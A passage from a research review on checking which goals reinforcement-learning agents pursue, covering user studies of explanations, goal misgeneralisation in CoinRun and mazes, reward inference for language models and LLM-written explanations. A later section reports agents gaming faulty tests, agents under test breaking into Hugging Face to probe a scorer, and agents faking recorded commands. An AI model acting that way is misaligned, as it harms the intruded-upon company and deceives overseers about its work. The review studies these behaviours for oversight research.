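*GANterfactual-RL* compares its users' score, about half the maximum, with the 60% that people scored with reward decomposition in Septon and colleagues' study. It concludes that altered pictures do nearly as well and have the advantage of working with agents that already exist. But the reward decomposition test was easier to guess. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the altered pictures would score about 45 and reward decomposition about 40. Since the agents and questions also differed, these scores don't show which explanation is better.

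A person could also name the important object without knowing the agent's goal. For the agent that avoided dying, the correct object was the ghost, but someone who thought the agent was chasing ghosts could have given the same answer and earned the point. On SWIM, "the number of servers" would be equally ambiguous, since an agent could consider it either to save money or to keep visitors happy.

### Letting people explain the agent themselves

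People may hold mistaken ideas about an agent that a fixed list of answers would miss. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) looked for such ideas by asking people to describe an agent in their own words. The paper is the journal version of a study first published in 2019. Its 124 participants were recruited at a university and had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI.

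Participants watched a single agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent attacked an object in one of four areas of the map. It gained points by damaging or destroying enemy forts and lost points if its own side suffered damage. Participants predicted each attack and gave their reasons, then saw what the agent did. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was either saliency maps, charts of the agent's reward channels, or both.

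At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions using four ideas, each worth a quarter of the full mark:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies instead of friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets.

Answers received small bonuses for extra insights and small deductions for misconceptions. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time.

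People who saw both charts and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen charts with everyone who hadn't, and found a significant difference. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

The descriptions also included insights that a multiple-choice test could easily have missed. Eight people, all of whom had seen the charts, noticed that the agent expected to lose points for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This expectation was a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring during training, and it still expected such accidents after exploration had stopped. A developer would want to know about this flaw, but most people who saw the charts did not mention it.

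Saliency maps seemed to help with other insights. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

Reward charts could also help people understand behaviour that looked wrong. The agent attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. Many people expected it to defend the city. Those who had seen the charts predicted these decisions better, and some explained that destroying a fort earned more points. None of the agent's six reward channels covered damage to enemy tanks, so a chart could show people that the agent lacked a reward they had assumed it had.

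At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. People who saw charts reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps. No group's predictions noticeably improved over the 14 decisions.

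The scoring also allowed someone to get full marks without knowing how the agent weighed damage to forts against damage to cities, because the four main ideas don't include that trade-off. Participants who saw charts were asked which reward bar was most important at each decision, which is close to asking which sub-goal an action served, but their answers did not count towards the score for the final description.

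### Testing the sub-goals of rejected actions

These tests measure different kinds of understanding, but none directly measures whether people know what a rejected action would have been good for.

| Question | Who asked it | What a correct answer can leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which goal does the agent have? | Towers and colleagues | how it balances several aims |
| Which reward matters more to it? | Septon and colleagues; Amitai and colleagues | which aim decided a particular choice |
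| Which objects matter most? | *GANterfactual-RL* | whether it seeks or avoids them |
| What will it do next? | Anderson and colleagues | why |
| How does it make decisions? | Anderson and colleagues | anything that the person did not think to mention |

COViz comes closest, because it shows people a rejected action and its outcome. But Amitai and colleagues used these outcomes to teach people about the agent's general priorities, and asked them only about those priorities. Someone can know that the SWIM agent puts user satisfaction first without knowing whether an extra server would have improved satisfaction, revenue or both.

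The question about which of two rewards matters more in general would be the easiest to adapt. Researchers could instead name a decision and a rejected action, then ask people whether the agent expected that action to do better, worse or about the same for each sub-goal. Asking an open question first would show whether people had thought of a reason missing from the list of sub-goals, such as avoiding the deduction for changes.

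People could still answer many of these questions from common sense. One way to avoid this is to train several agents on different rewards, because the same rejected action can then serve a sub-goal for one agent but not for another.

Suppose one SWIM agent is rewarded for revenue and another isn't. Both have set the dimmer to 0 on a busy site, and both decide against adding a server. The agent rewarded for revenue would have used the extra capacity to turn the dimmer up and show more optional content, so the server would have increased revenue. The other agent would have left the dimmer at 0, because optional content would only slow the site down, so the server would have added no revenue. Someone who always answers that more servers mean more revenue will be wrong about the second agent. To get both right, they need to understand what each agent would have done next.

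Researchers could make the test harder by weighting each agent's goals more equally. Most of the agents in these studies had one dominant aim, and people already struggled with the Fast and Furious agent, whose two largest rewards were 8 and 5. The SWIM agent's closest decisions may be even harder.

The participants would also need to be developers, because they can change the reward function. Nearly all the people in these studies were members of the public or students without training in AI. The software engineers who used the SWIM dashboard answered questions about rejected actions, but they all studied the same agent. Developers may read reward charts more accurately than the public, but they may also be more confident when they misread one.

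## Checking that the named sub-goal is the one the agent pursues

In goal identification, an answer is correct if it matches the reward function used in training. But an agent may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when such an agent acts competently in a new situation but towards the wrong goal. A developer can therefore read a chart of reward channels correctly and still be wrong about what the agent pursues.

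### A coin that always lay in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for collecting a coin, which also ended the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

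The training levels could not have revealed which goal the agent pursued, because in each of them an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply runs right take the same path and earn the same reward. More levels of that kind would not have helped, nor would checking the reward function, which was correct. The proofs of ambiguity discussed earlier concern an observer who cannot tell two goals apart, but in this case the agent's own training did not distinguish between them either.

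Even with the coin moved, telling whether the agent pursues coins requires comparing its collection rate with that of a program that ignores them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved or jumped right at random collected it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

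The agent's wrong goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Their agent had two networks, one that chose actions and one that estimated values. The value network gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The reward therefore pointed to the coin, the value estimates to the wall, and the behaviour to running right.

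The SWIM agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so no second network can make choices that differ from them. A channel's name can still mislead, because the channel is named for the reward it learned to predict, and the network may rely on other cues to predict that reward. If the CoinRun agent had also chosen by action values, with separate channels for coins and time, its coin channel would probably have predicted a high reward at the end of every level, with or without a coin. A dashboard would then have shown the coin as the agent's reason for running right.

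### How much variety prevents the mistake

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

Other tasks need more levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few may not be enough. If each level is scored between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave the wrong goal in place. In two of their three grid worlds, standard training produced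 agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals, while in the third, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. When a program calculated that score exactly, their strongest method worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. However, developers usually have to estimate the best score, and with estimates the method did worse than standard training in the most complex environment. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, and a developer looking for a mistake in the reward function can't assume that.

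It would help to know in advance which wrong goal an agent is likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then let them choose between two objects in 276 test environments, one for each possible pair. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a model that gave each object a single score and assumed Boltzmann choice correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, even though nothing in the training required such consistent preferences.

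Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. There is probably no simple rule for predicting which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

Training an agent on a new goal may not erase the old one. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained for three million steps on one object and then three million on another, and they still valued features of the first object afterwards. So if a developer using online reinforcement learning corrects the reward function of a running agent, the agent may keep some of the priorities it learned from the old function.

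### Tests that could prove the name wrong

A good test puts the agent in a situation where the named sub-goal and its rivals would lead to different actions. The developer should switch off learning and exploration first. Otherwise the agent may learn a new goal during the test, or take a random action that looks like evidence against the named sub-goal.

One way to check a named sub-goal is to separate it from what usually accompanies it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Suppose the dashboard lists user satisfaction as the SWIM agent's reason for adding servers. Heavy traffic and slow responses usually occur together, so the agent may just add servers whenever many requests arrive. The developer could simulate a busy day on which each request needs so little computing that responses stay fast, with the dimmer already at 1. Another server would then improve neither satisfaction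 nor revenue. If the agent adds one anyway, that is evidence against the dashboard's explanation.

The way an agent fails can help show whether it is pursuing a goal. An agent that alternately adds and removes servers has probably just met a situation it can't handle. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether some goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed set of habits does. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was pursuing a goal if it walked to the goal's former location, and 0.07 if it had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for SWIM a developer would have to judge by eye.

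Another approach is to remove the conflict between the sub-goals. If the agent keeps the dimmer at 0 on a busy site to protect satisfaction, it should raise the dimmer once traffic falls and the site has spare capacity. If it leaves the dimmer at 0, it had some other reason or undervalues the revenue it could earn.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a maze with keys and chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which showed that it had come to pursue keys as a goal in themselves and not just as a means of opening chests.

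A developer with reward channels can also change a weight and predict the new choice. In the earlier three-action example, the agent does nothing because its total is 11.0, against 10.7 for adding a server. If w is the new weight on costs, the totals are

doing nothing: 14.0 − 3.0w

adding a server: 14.3 − 3.6w.

They are equal at w = 0.5, the threshold given earlier, and below it adding a server should win. Other changes give other predictions:

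| Change of weight | Do nothing | Add server | Remove server | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.00 | 10.70 | 9.10 | Do nothing |
| Costs from 1 to 0.4 | 12.80 | 12.86 | 10.66 | Add server |
| Costs from 1 to 6 | −4.00 | −7.30 | −3.90 | Remove server |
| Satisfaction from 4 to 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.90 | Do nothing |

These predictions can settle a disagreement about why the agent didn't add a server. If satisfaction was the reason, the agent should add one when the weight on satisfaction is much lower. But even cutting that weight by 90% leaves the choice unchanged, whereas a smaller cut in the weight on costs reverses it.

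If the agent makes the predicted choices, the dashboard is showing the numbers the agent uses. The test would reveal swapped labels for revenue and costs, because lowering the real weight on costs would then have an effect that the developer had not predicted from the displayed numbers. It would not reveal that the network underestimates what a new server will do, because the developer's prediction uses the same faulty estimate.

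### What retraining changes

The threshold of one half holds only while the value estimates stay fixed, because those estimates are based on the agent continuing to behave as it did under the old weights.

Suppose the developer lowers the weight on costs to 0.6. Under the old estimates, doing nothing still scores higher than adding a server, 12.20 to 12.14. But an agent trained with this weight might run more servers later and use them to show more optional content. If that raised the revenue value of adding a server now from 4.5 to 4.6, and nothing else changed, adding one would score higher, 12.24 to 12.20. The old estimates described the old agent correctly but would have predicted the wrong action for the new one.

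Retraining shows what kind of agent the new reward function produces, which a developer needs to know before releasing that agent. To find out what decided the old agent's choice, the developer can instead change a weight while keeping the estimates fixed. Because old goals can persist through retraining, the developer should train several agents from scratch as well as continuing to train the old one. If the continued agent behaves differently from all the fresh ones, its earlier training is a likely cause.

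### Agents with no channels to read

Many current agents are language models trained with reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with software tools. This training often gives a single score, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and it usually follows other training stages that also shape behaviour. Such an agent has no chart that splits the value of an action into satisfaction, revenue and costs, so developers have to rely on less direct evidence.

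Researchers can check whether they have named the right sub-goal by watching how the agent behaves in varied situations. On most programming tasks, solving the user's problem and passing the tests require the same code, but not if a faulty test rejects every correct solution. An agent that reports the fault is behaving as if its goal is to solve the problem, while one that writes special code to satisfy the test is behaving as if its goal is to pass. This evidence can mislead, because an agent that recognises an artificial exercise may act differently in real work.

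Language-model agents also write out their reasoning, which can help distinguish between motives that lead to the same act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organisation METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR based this judgement on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted and about 1,300 transcripts containing their raw reasoning.

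That is far more than an observer of SWIM would have, but it has gaps. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their results, although every case that METR saw was small. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its judgement covers what the agents were trying to do but not which reward had taught them to do it.

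Written reasoning is weaker evidence if training rewarded the reasoning itself, because the agent may have learned to write what scores well. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid such training. Even without it, an agent may leave out something that influenced its choice.

The agent's own account of its goals has a similar problem. If a CoinRun agent were also trained to answer "What are you after?" with "the coin", it would give that answer in every level, including those where it ran straight past the coin. Such an account is useful evidence of the agent's goal only if it predicts choices that training did not already pair with the answer.

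### Fitting a reward to a language model's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more systematic way to use behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied it to the training goals of language models. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues object that existing methods usually return a single reward function, which hides how many others would fit the same behaviour. Their method returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead.

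Researchers tested the inference method on a goal they already knew. They trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and collected pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from before this training and one from after. The method assumes that the later answer is usually better under the reward being inferred. It describes each answer by a list of numerical features and infers how much weight each feature has in that reward.

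Bou and colleagues feed in the pairs over several rounds and check that the distribution narrows. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts. The reward estimate should become less certain on these prompts, but it becomes overconfident if it has learned a shortcut. Finally, they train the original model on the inferred reward and report that toxicity fell by an amount comparable to training on the true reward.

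The narrowing of the reported uncertainty is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others to keep the calculation manageable. If two features always rise and fall together, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did, the data determine only the sum of their weights. But if the calculation considers one weight at a time, each looks well determined given the other. The reported uncertainty would then shrink with every round even though nothing had shown which feature mattered.

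Retraining does not fully solve this, because a CoinRun agent trained on a reward for reaching the end would do just as well on ordinary levels as one trained on coins. The inferred reward for toxicity could likewise pass the test on familiar prompts and fail on others. Bou and colleagues also treat each answer as a single decision, so their test provides little evidence about agents that take many steps to complete a task.

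Most work on longer reasoning has had another purpose. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each step of an expert model's reasoning to train other models. It aims to recover only a reward from the same family as the original, rather than the original itself.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers learned a reward from expert reasoning and trained language models on it. The learned reward was a usable training signal overall, but it could rise without a lasting increase in the share of new questions that the model answered correctly. This was more common with rewards that scored the reasoning in finer detail. A rising reward is therefore not enough to show that a model is getting better at the experts' goal.

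A fitted reward is easier to check if people can read it. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward function as computer code and revises it until it fits expert behaviour. *GRACE* tests this on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. A developer could spot a missing sub-goal in such code much sooner than in a list of numerical weights. But readable code can still be wrong. Given only ordinary CoinRun levels, a language model would probably write a reward for collecting the coin, even if the agent was pursuing something else, because that is usually the aim of such games.

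### Explanations that language models write

The same background knowledge is a problem when a language model explains another agent, as Chat4XAI does for adaptive services. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on two simple control tasks. Each model explained an agent's action in 15 situations per task, and the researchers scored every explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and again for fidelity. Soundness meant being logical and right about what the action does. Fidelity meant naming the inputs that had influenced the agent most, according to a separate calculation.

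The harder task was Lunar Lander. Some models also criticised and revised their explanations before giving a final version:

| Model | Soundness | Fidelity | Soundness after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Current models would probably do better than most of these. But a perfect score would not show that a model can identify an agent's goal, because the prompt stated the goal. The prompt also listed how much each input had influenced the action, so a high fidelity score mainly shows that the model used that list. The two scores are close partly because an unsound explanation automatically got 0 for fidelity.

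Belouadah and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that is closer to the question here. In it, language models had difficulty working out how agents make decisions when given only records of the agents' behaviour.

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether language models' explanations come from the record or from memory. Three models explained why an agent had failed in 44 Lunar Lander landings, with and without a disguise that removed every mention of the game's name and reversed the way the prompt presented the state.

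The explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct when the game was disguised, but they remained at least as helpful. This suggests that both models had partly relied on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own. One of the researchers checked all the scores and found them mostly reliable. The disguise may also have been inadequate, since a model could still recognise a falling object from the numbers.

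Neither test covered sub-goals. Disguising SWIM would require hiding more than the website's name, because any language model has learned that servers cost money. Researchers could train one agent with a weight on running costs and another without, then give a language model the record of each agent's decisions under neutral labels. If the model attributes both agents' decisions to remove a server to saving money, its explanation is based on websites in general rather than on the particular agent.
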